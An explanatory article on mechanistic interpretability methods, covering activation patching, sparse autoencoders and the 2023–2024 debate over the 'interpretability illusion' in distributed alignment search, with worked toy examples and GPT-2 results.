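# How mechanistic interpretability researchers received critiques of sparse autoencoders and activation patching

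## Patching, sparse autoencoders and the people who work on them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal workings. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. This can produce a capable system without anyone knowing quite how it works, because nobody writes its internal procedures by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for understanding in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: researchers understand a network when their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

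Mechanistic interpretability researchers have relied heavily on two tools. Activation patching tests whether a given part of a network affects its answer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the network's internal state into a large set of simpler pieces, in the hope that each will mean one thing. Between 2023 and 2026, several researchers, including some who had helped develop the tools, argued that both can give misleading or unhelpful results.

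### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that part of the network produces for a given input. Researchers call the main vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small open models including Pythia-70M, in which this vector has 512 numbers. Inside each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. The individual units of the MLP are its neurons.

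An activation with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and many researchers expect concepts to lie along directions in that space. A direction is defined by 512 weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how far the activation points in that direction. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Another reason to expect directions is that networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so later layers can read or change a concept with little distortion if it lies on a straight line.

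Researchers still dispute how far this linear representation hypothesis holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls the strong version, in which every concept has its own clean and universal direction, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It accepts that directions approximate some concepts well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the claim is well defined only for a specific model, location, concept definition and dataset.

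Many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, noted how convenient it would be if each neuron fired for one thing, such as the colour red. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

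The leading explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, a network can represent each concept with its own nearly perpendicular direction, with only occasional interference. Elhage and colleagues reproduced this in a small network with five features and two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were common, but more than two when they were rare.

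Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features, though. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model can assign the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and must split its probability among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. So training favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. The Anthropic team had tried to build networks whose neurons each respond to one feature, and this argument, together with failed experiments, persuaded them to decompose ordinary networks after training instead.

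### Activation patching, step by step

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Which part of it supplies the city? *PatchLens* (2026) lays out the experiment as three runs of the model:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and note the normal answer.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the MLP output of one layer at one token, overwrite the activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Let the remaining layers carry on as usual.

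If the third run gives "Paris", the overwritten component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) interpret the same example this way. In practice the result usually falls between the two answers, so researchers compare the model's raw scores, or logits, for "Paris" and "Rome". Then they repeat the run for every layer and position of interest.

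The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so anything in the model that handles English or locations in general has the same value for both, and patching doesn't change it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. The older technique of ablation, which sets activations to zero, lacks this control and disturbs everything the component carries.

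The direction of patching also matters, a point Heimersheim and Nanda call underrated. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but breaking either one ruins the behaviour. If either component alone is enough, restoring one works, and breaking one seems harmless because the other still produces the behaviour. Real models contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

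Researchers can also replace only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions, which is called subspace patching. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns those directions by gradient descent. Researchers usually score both methods by interchange accuracy, the share of cases in which the patch changes the model's answer as predicted.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Patching needs somebody to pick a component first. An SAE proposes the components. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the model under study, and it has two halves. Written for an activation **x**, the encoder is

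f(**x**) = ReLU(W**x** + **b**)

and the decoder is

**x̂** = **c** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + … + fₘ(**x**)**d**ₘ

Here W, **b**, **c** and the directions **d**ᵢ are all learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each fᵢ is a latent, a single number for how strongly direction **d**ᵢ is present. There are many more latents than numbers in **x**. Training then minimises, on average over a huge sample of activations, the loss

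L(**x**) = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, so training pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from only a few of them, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplies each fᵢ in the second term by the length of **d**ᵢ. Without a correction like this, training can lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match, which leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Later variants get sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents, and JumpReLU SAEs set any latent below a learned threshold to zero.

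Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the distinction between the directions an SAE learns and the concepts the model uses. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) prefer "latent" in *Gemma Scope* for this reason. The loss doesn't reward a latent for matching a human concept or for influencing the model's output, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

Some latents pass the check very well. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and closely examined a set of 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron was equivalent to it, and forcing the latent to a high value made the model produce Arabic script.

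Nobody can inspect thousands of latents by hand, so researchers use a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of it. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the latent will be active in other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

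The scores that Cunningham and colleagues list for the first five latents of one SAE vary widely. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, words with the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. On average, their latents scored well above random directions and standard statistical decompositions in early layers. The lead over one of those decompositions was gone by the fourth layer, and the final layer showed hardly any improvement. Bricken and colleagues also had a person rate latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even guess at an interpretation, and the median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. However, the rater was one of the authors, and the sample covered only 162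 latents and neurons. The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights as a control. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged automatic scoring useful but warned that it may introduce systematic biases.

### Probes, steering and baselines

Two techniques that need less compute compete with SAEs. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. It needs labelled examples, and a good score shows only that the activations contain the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations and that the model may not use what a probe finds. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that a probe can separate two classes even when no consistent direction exists for changing one into the other.

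Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several examples, including a "harmfulness" direction that makes models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Increasing the Arabic latent's activation was also steering, using a direction from an SAE.

A baseline is a simpler or deliberately uninformative method that a new method should beat. The choice of baseline matters a lot for SAEs because, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge, they can be highly expensive and difficult to train, unlike probes and steering vectors. An SAE that only matches a probe at detecting a known property does not justify the expense. The best argument for the expense is that SAEs can discover properties researchers weren't looking for. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing computer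 data as ordinary characters, and could not at first see how the third differed from the others. It turned out to respond to base64 that encodes readable text, a property nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

### The spread of sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2024

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had proposed SAEs for this purpose in a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI alignment. Cunningham and colleagues built on the proposal in September 2023, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October. Both groups worked with small models, so the obvious doubt was whether the method would work on large ones.

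Anthropic answered in May 2024 with SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Templeton and colleagues found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code and deception, many of which responded across languages and to images as well as text. Fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a test on ten million tokens. A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reported OpenAI's version, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

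Claude and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outsiders could do little with these results. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs that anyone could download. It covers every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and selected layers of the 27B version, with more than 400 SAEs in the main release and over 2,000 counting variants of different sparsity. Training took more than a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations, which few universities could have paid for. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field still had no agreed measure of SAE quality. In 2025 Google extended the suite to the Gemma 3 family with Gemma Scope 2.

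### Who does the research and where it appears

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, who represent the field fairly well as it stood in January 2025. Their affiliations include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, the nonprofits EleutherAI, FAR AI and METR, and universities such as MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Melbourne. The two lead authors are from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. One author lists MATS (formerly SERI MATS), a mentoring programme that brings newcomers into alignment research. A good deal of the work on both sides of the argument has come out of MATS. Cunningham listed it as an affiliation on the 2023 SAE paper, and Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange listed it on their critique of subspace patching.

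The field is small, and some people have more than one role in it. Hoagy Cunningham was among Anthropic's authors by May 2024. Neel Nanda co-wrote Gemma Scope, the Makelov critique and the guide to activation patching.

Some of the research is published at academic venues. The papers by Cunningham, Gao and Makelov and their colleagues all appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and Gemma Scope appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop. Anthropic publishes its main interpretability papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Much more research appears on the Alignment Forum and on LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site. The same post often appears on both, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* did. The standard of proof there varies, sometimes deliberately. Google DeepMind's team described its 2024 update as material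 below its bar for a paper, included negative results, and told readers to expect some of it to be wrong. Researchers also announce and argue over results on X. Influence is therefore hard to trace, since a critique can change what people do without being formally cited.

### Two older warnings

Doubts about convincing but empty explanations are older than SAEs. In 2018 the popular way to explain an image classifier's decision was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly drove it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several of these methods in two ways. First, they replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a model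 trained on the correct labels. If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change a great deal in both cases.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because they gave nearly the same picture whatever had happened to the weights. Their output looked much like that of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model. Since edges tend to outline the object, the maps looked right to people.

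The test also has limits. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because noise differs from one run to the next. They also found that randomising a layer can leave much of a network's behaviour intact, in which case an accurate explanation should stay partly the same. And Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did better than plain gradients when they blurred parts of the image and measured how the model's output changed. They objected to ranking methods by this one test, though they accepted that an explanation should depend on what the model has learned. Their objection seems right, because passing the test proves little and failing it is only grounds for suspicion.

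The second warning came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which examined Google's language model BERT by the standard method of collecting the sentences that activate a neuron most. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed clearly to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed just as clearly to detect historical events, or perhaps sentences that open with a date. Sentences from novels suggested a third pattern. Across four datasets, the average neuron showed about 2.5 distinct patterns.

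Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest out along almost any direction will have something in common, and because each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The study was small, with 25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions, and most of it concerned one layer of one model. Still, it showed that a clear pattern in a direction's top examples is weak evidence of what the direction means. The same problem arises when researchers judge a latent by its most activating passages, which is why Bricken and colleagues sampled passages across the whole range of activity and Cunningham and colleagues included random directions among their baselines.

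*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) groups both findings with the later critiques of SAEs and patching. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which brain scans, analyzed with the standard statistics of the time, appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper recommends a safeguard based on the work of Adebayo and colleagues, which is to rerun the whole analysis on the same network with random weights and report how much of the result survives. Makelov and colleagues also cite both older papers in their introduction, where they describe mechanistic interpretability as a subfield that seeks to avoid these pitfalls through a rigorous, low-level account of what a model computes.

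## 2023: patching a subspace can mislead

An MLP layer or an attention head usually carries several features, so patching the whole component can't isolate a single feature. Patching a subspace can isolate one if researchers choose the right directions. In March 2023, a team at Stanford published DAS, a method that searches for such directions. Later that year, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change a model's answer in the predicted way even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to reach the answer. Neel Nanda had the original idea, and Makelov and Lange developed it.

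### Patching along a direction

In the landmark example, call the Eiffel Tower prompt A and the Colosseum prompt B. Let act_A and act_B be the activations of the same component on each, and let **v** be a direction of length 1. The projection p_A measures how far act_A points along **v**, and p_B does the same for act_B. Patching from A into B along **v** replaces act_B with

act_B + (p_A − p_B)**v**

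The new activation has A's value along **v** and keeps B's value along every direction perpendicular to **v**. If **v** is the direction of a single neuron, the patch copies that neuron's value. For a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions, the patch adds one such correction for each direction.

### How distributed alignment search learns the direction

There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to search them. With DAS, they start from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows, then look for where the network represents each variable of that algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where".

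Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to show why checking neurons one by one isn't enough. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. This always gives the right answer. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and a researcher patches in the first neuron's value from a run where both inputs are 1. If that neuron held the first input, the answer should become "true". But the sum only reaches about 1.54, because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees separates the inputs. If the researcher patches the first number there and then rotates the activation forward again, the sum is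 about 1.88 and the answer becomes "true".

DAS learns such a rotation from examples:

1. The researcher chooses a place in the network and the number of dimensions for each variable in the hypothesis.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the hypothesised algorithm gives the answer that the patched network ought to produce.
3. DAS rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network.
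4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the predicted ones. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

When the researcher allows only one dimension, the result is a single direction **v**.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs, as in (A, A, B, B), or in neither, as in (A, B, C, D), and "false" if they match in only one, as in (A, B, C, C). They hypothesized that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The best subspaces DAS found for these two intermediate results had an interchange accuracy of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca and made the number of dimensions learnable too. Researchers were still studying DAS in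 late 2025, when *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* described it as activation patching in a transformed basis.

Two results in the original paper already suggested caution about high scores. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", with 100% interchange accuracy. But that subspace split almost perfectly into two parts that only identified the two words. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the matching task. DAS couldn't raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as evidence that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out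 of random structure. The result also meant that a large enough layer contains directions DAS can exploit even when the network has learned nothing.

### Deriving the illusion

A patch along **v** can change the answer only if two conditions hold. The activations must differ along **v**, since otherwise p_A − p_B is zero and nothing changes. Moving the activation along **v** must also be able to affect the output. A direction that carries the feature in the model's own computation meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues noticed that **v** can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions, each of which meets only one:

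**v** = (**n** + **r**)/√2

Here **n** and **r** are perpendicular unit vectors. The two inputs differ along **n**, but this direction is causally disconnected, meaning that nothing later in the model depends on it. The direction **r** is dormant, meaning that a change along it could alter the output, but its value hardly varies in normal runs.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a weight matrix W to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, W turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the activation space, have no effect on the output. These dimensions make up the null space of W, and the perpendicular directions, which do affect the output, make up its row space.

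Because **r** has the same value on both inputs, the whole difference in projection comes from **n**:

p_A − p_B = (**n**·act_A − **n**·act_B)/√2

The patch multiplies this difference by **v**, which moves the activation along **n** and **r** together. Multiplying by W then removes the part along **n**, and the layer's output changes by

½(**n**·act_A − **n**·act_B)W**r**

Patching along **v** turns a difference that had no effect on the output into a push along a direction the model wasn't using. This requires both components of **v**, because W removes **n** and there is no difference along **r** to copy. If **v** makes an angle α with **n**, the push is proportional to cos α sin α, so it is largest at 45 degrees, where **v** is an equal mixture of **n** and **r**.

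### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs its own input. It multiplies the input x by the weights [1, 0, 1] to get the hidden vector (x, 0, x), then applies the weights [0, 2, 1] to get the output 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third passes the input through.

Now patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along [1, 1, 0]/√2. The projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2) × [1, 1, 0]/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. By its effect on the output, this patch is indistinguishable from one on the third unit:

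| Patch from 5 into 1 | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction [1, 1, 0]/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along [1, 1, 0]/√2 gives the second unit a value of 2, although it is zero in every normal run. In the last row, patching both units in full does nothing, even though patching one direction in the plane they span changes the answer completely. Patching part of a component can therefore have an effect even when patching the whole component has none.

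The real direction can't be determined from the toy network alone. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the axes makes [1, 1, 0]/√2 the axis that carries the whole signal, with a disconnected and a dormant axis beside it. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with activations elsewhere, and that it makes sense to treat components as separate units because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs. In 2024, researchers disputed whether "illusion" was the right word.

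### The test on GPT-2 Small

The first real test used indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Wang's team had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the two groups of heads.

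Makelov and colleagues generated sentences from 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places. They kept half of each, and one of their three sentence templates, for testing. In about 99% of the test sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one. They then patched between sentences that differed only in which of the two names came first. If a patch transfers the position signal, the model should wrongly answer with the repeated name.

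They used DAS to learn one direction among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Their main measure was the percentage fall in the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. This difference averaged about 3.3 without patching. A fall of more than 100% means that the repeated name now usually has the higher logit. Interchange accuracy here is the share of patches after which the model gives the repeated name.

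| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
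| Residual stream: null-space part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results match the pattern in the toy network. Patching one direction removes almost half of the logit difference, yet patching every neuron in the layer slightly increases it. Removing the direction's null-space part, which can't influence the output by itself, eliminates most of the effect. The remaining 13.5% suggests that the row-space part is only approximately dormant. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the derivation predicts. Sentences with different name orders differ much more along the null-space part than along the row-space part.

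The residual-stream direction barely depends on its null-space part. Every direction in the residual stream matters to some later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads don't read it. This again puts three quarters of the dimensions in the null space, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. As independent evidence for the learned direction, they calculated, without DAS, which change in the residual stream would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The only heads whose output along the learned direction depended on name order were also the ones in layers 7 and 8 that Wang's team had identified.

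The obvious weakness is the MLP direction's interchange accuracy of 4.2%. A researcher who looked only at that figure would have dismissed the direction. Makelov and colleagues reply that one component shouldn't be expected to change the answer alone, because four heads write the position signal and three do most of the reading. They add that three components with an effect this large would change it. That seems fair, but it means the danger in this task is that a researcher mistakes the MLP for one of several contributors, rather than for the place where the model stores name order. Larger subspaces didn't change the results much. Patching 100 dimensions in the MLP increased the reduction in logit difference to 62% and interchange accuracy to 13%. These figures dropped to 17% and 2% when the team separated the null-space and row-space parts and patched both.

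Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the layer 8 MLP really does help with the task in a way Wang's team had missed. They made an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the real one's. They then ran DAS on its neurons and added the change caused by the patch to the real layer's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference by even more than the original one. So a direction like this can exist because of where the layer sits, whatever the layer has learned. The test is much like the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps, and it is probably the best evidence in the paper that the MLP direction explains little about the model.

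### Factual recall and weight editing

In the second experiment, the patches often did change the answer. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, covering eight relations, that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls correctly. For each pair, they used DAS to learn an MLP direction that would make the model complete one fact with the other's answer, for example by putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They patched at the last token of the subject (here, the landmark's name). The effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation made a negligible difference. However, finding a direction that works for one pair of facts is easier than finding one that works for unseen names and sentences. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues say the effect seems to be strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

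The experiment also helps explain a puzzle about editing facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a rank-1 edit to the output matrix of one MLP layer, from W to W + **ab**ᵀ. The vector **b** determines how strongly each activation triggers the edit, and **a** is what the edit adds to the layer's output. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, helped Meng's team choose the layer. It adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, which spoils the answer, and then restores activations from the clean run to see which ones bring the answer back.

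In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers that tracing identifies. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer they tried except the last, so it worked well even where tracing didn't locate the fact.

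Hase and colleagues looked for a connection between tracing and editing in four other editing problems. These included erasing a fact and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, the 2nd of which closely resembles tracing. Across all the problems and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. They suggested that an edit in one layer might override information from others, but they found this surprising, because swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it. They left the explanation to future work.

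Makelov and colleagues show that every patch along one direction has a matching rank-1 weight edit, including patches that work through a dormant direction. Suppose a patch changes an MLP's output at some token by a vector **a**, and **b** is a vector whose dot product with the unpatched activation at that token is 1. Changing the MLP's output weights from W to W + **ab**ᵀ then also adds exactly **a** to the output there. Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent and applies to every token, but this made a negligible difference to the predictions in their tests on GPT-2 XL.

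They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with ROME edits and looking for an intervention along one direction that did nearly the same thing. This wasn't strictly a patch, since it set the projection to zero and let **v** have any length, but the same reasoning applies. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part, the intervention's score for producing the new answer fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success.

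This explains well how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The layer needs only to have some activity that distinguishes the subject and to be able to write the new answer into the residual stream. This doesn't prove that all ROME edits work this way, because the match was approximate and held only in some layers. The edits are still legitimate, since their purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer held the fact. Hase and colleagues had similarly concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that tracing can still show where a model carries information.

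### How common the problem might be

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions wherever an MLP lies between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. This arrangement is very common in the circuits researchers have mapped. In the conference version, they call their argument informal and say they don't prove it.

A dormant direction should exist because W has many more inputs than outputs and is effectively full rank in the models Makelov and colleagues examined. Some pattern of neuron activity will therefore write any given vector to the residual stream, including the one that carries the feature, whether or not that pattern ever occurs. A disconnected direction should exist because the MLP reads the residual stream, so its neurons reflect the feature even if the layer doesn't use it. The layer's nonlinear step could in principle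 destroy this information, so they compared the geometry of GPT-2 Small's activations before that step with the geometry after it, keeping only the null-space part. The two matched well, with an r² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except the first.

The argument makes it plausible that these directions are widespread. It is weaker evidence of how often they would mislead researchers, which also depends on where researchers run DAS and what they check afterwards.

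It does bear on another reading of the GPT-2 Small result, in which the MLP contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel. In the toy network, the directions [1, 1, 0]/√2 and [1, −1, 0]/√2 behave like this. They contribute x and −x to the output, and a patch along one of them stops the contributions from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their patching results fit this reading too. They consider it unlikely because nearly perfect cancellation should be rare, and because every MLP between the two groups of heads would probably contain such a pair. It would be strange for all those MLPs to be involved in a task that seems to use few components.

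They advise running DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through the residual stream there, so no signal at that token can bypass the patch as it can bypass an MLP. They also advise researchers to find out which components write to the direction and which read from it, rather than rely on the change in output alone. For an MLP, a quick first check is to remove the null-space part of the direction and patch again. They didn't recommend giving up DAS, which had found the residual-stream direction as well as the misleading one. Atticus Geiger, the first author of the DAS paper, gave them extensive feedback and became a co-author of the conference version.

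## 2024: the authors of distributed alignment search reply

The DAS paper's five authors responded in January 2024, joined by Jing Huang and Aryaman Arora of Stanford. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that DAS can find directions that combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one, and that such directions will be common in MLP layers. But they reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods ought to find them.

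They also argue that the critics' test for illusions rejects sound directions, and that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The first argument depends on a detail of scaling and mostly fails. The second is partly right, especially about factual recall.

### The test for an illusion

Makelov and colleagues suspect an illusion if most of a direction's effect disappears when they patch along its row-space part alone. Wu and colleagues express this in algebra. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, act_A − act_B, and write **v** = **v**_null + **v**_row. Patching along **v** changes the MLP layer's output by

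(Δ·**v**_null)W**v**_row + (Δ·**v**_row)W**v**_row

because W turns **v**_null into zero. The second term is what a patch along **v**_row would do alone. The first comes from the difference along the null space, which the layer normally discards. Wu and colleagues define the "illusion effect" as the model's response to the whole patch minus its response to the second term alone.

They then apply the test to the critics' own toy network, with hidden vector (x, 0, x) and output weights [0, 2, 1]. The third unit passes the input to the output, so Makelov and colleagues consider [0, 0, 1] the faithful direction. However, this direction has both a row-space part, [0, 0.4, 0.2], and a null-space part, [0, −0.4, 0.8].

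Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5. Along the row-space part, the difference between the two activations is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 × [0, 0.4, 0.2] = [0, 0.32, 0.16], and the output rises by 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The effect is four-fifths smaller, so under this test the faithful direction seems to count as an illusion.

This calculation leaves the row-space part at its original length of about 0.45. A patch along a vector shorter than 1 transfers too little, because the vector's length scales both the difference the patch measures and the amount it adds back. Rescaled to length 1, the row-space part is [0, 2, 1]/√5, and the difference along it is 4/√5. The patch adds 4/5 × [0, 2, 1] = [0, 1.6, 0.8], and the output rises by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, to 5. This is the whole effect, so the direction passes.

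Makelov and colleagues' definitions imply the version of the test that uses vectors of length 1. Their patching formula takes a unit vector, and their appendix extends it to larger subspaces using an orthonormal basis (mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1). The appendix describes the test as a patch along the part of a subspace perpendicular to the null space. That description doesn't mention length, but a subspace has no length, so the length of 1 comes from the patching formula.

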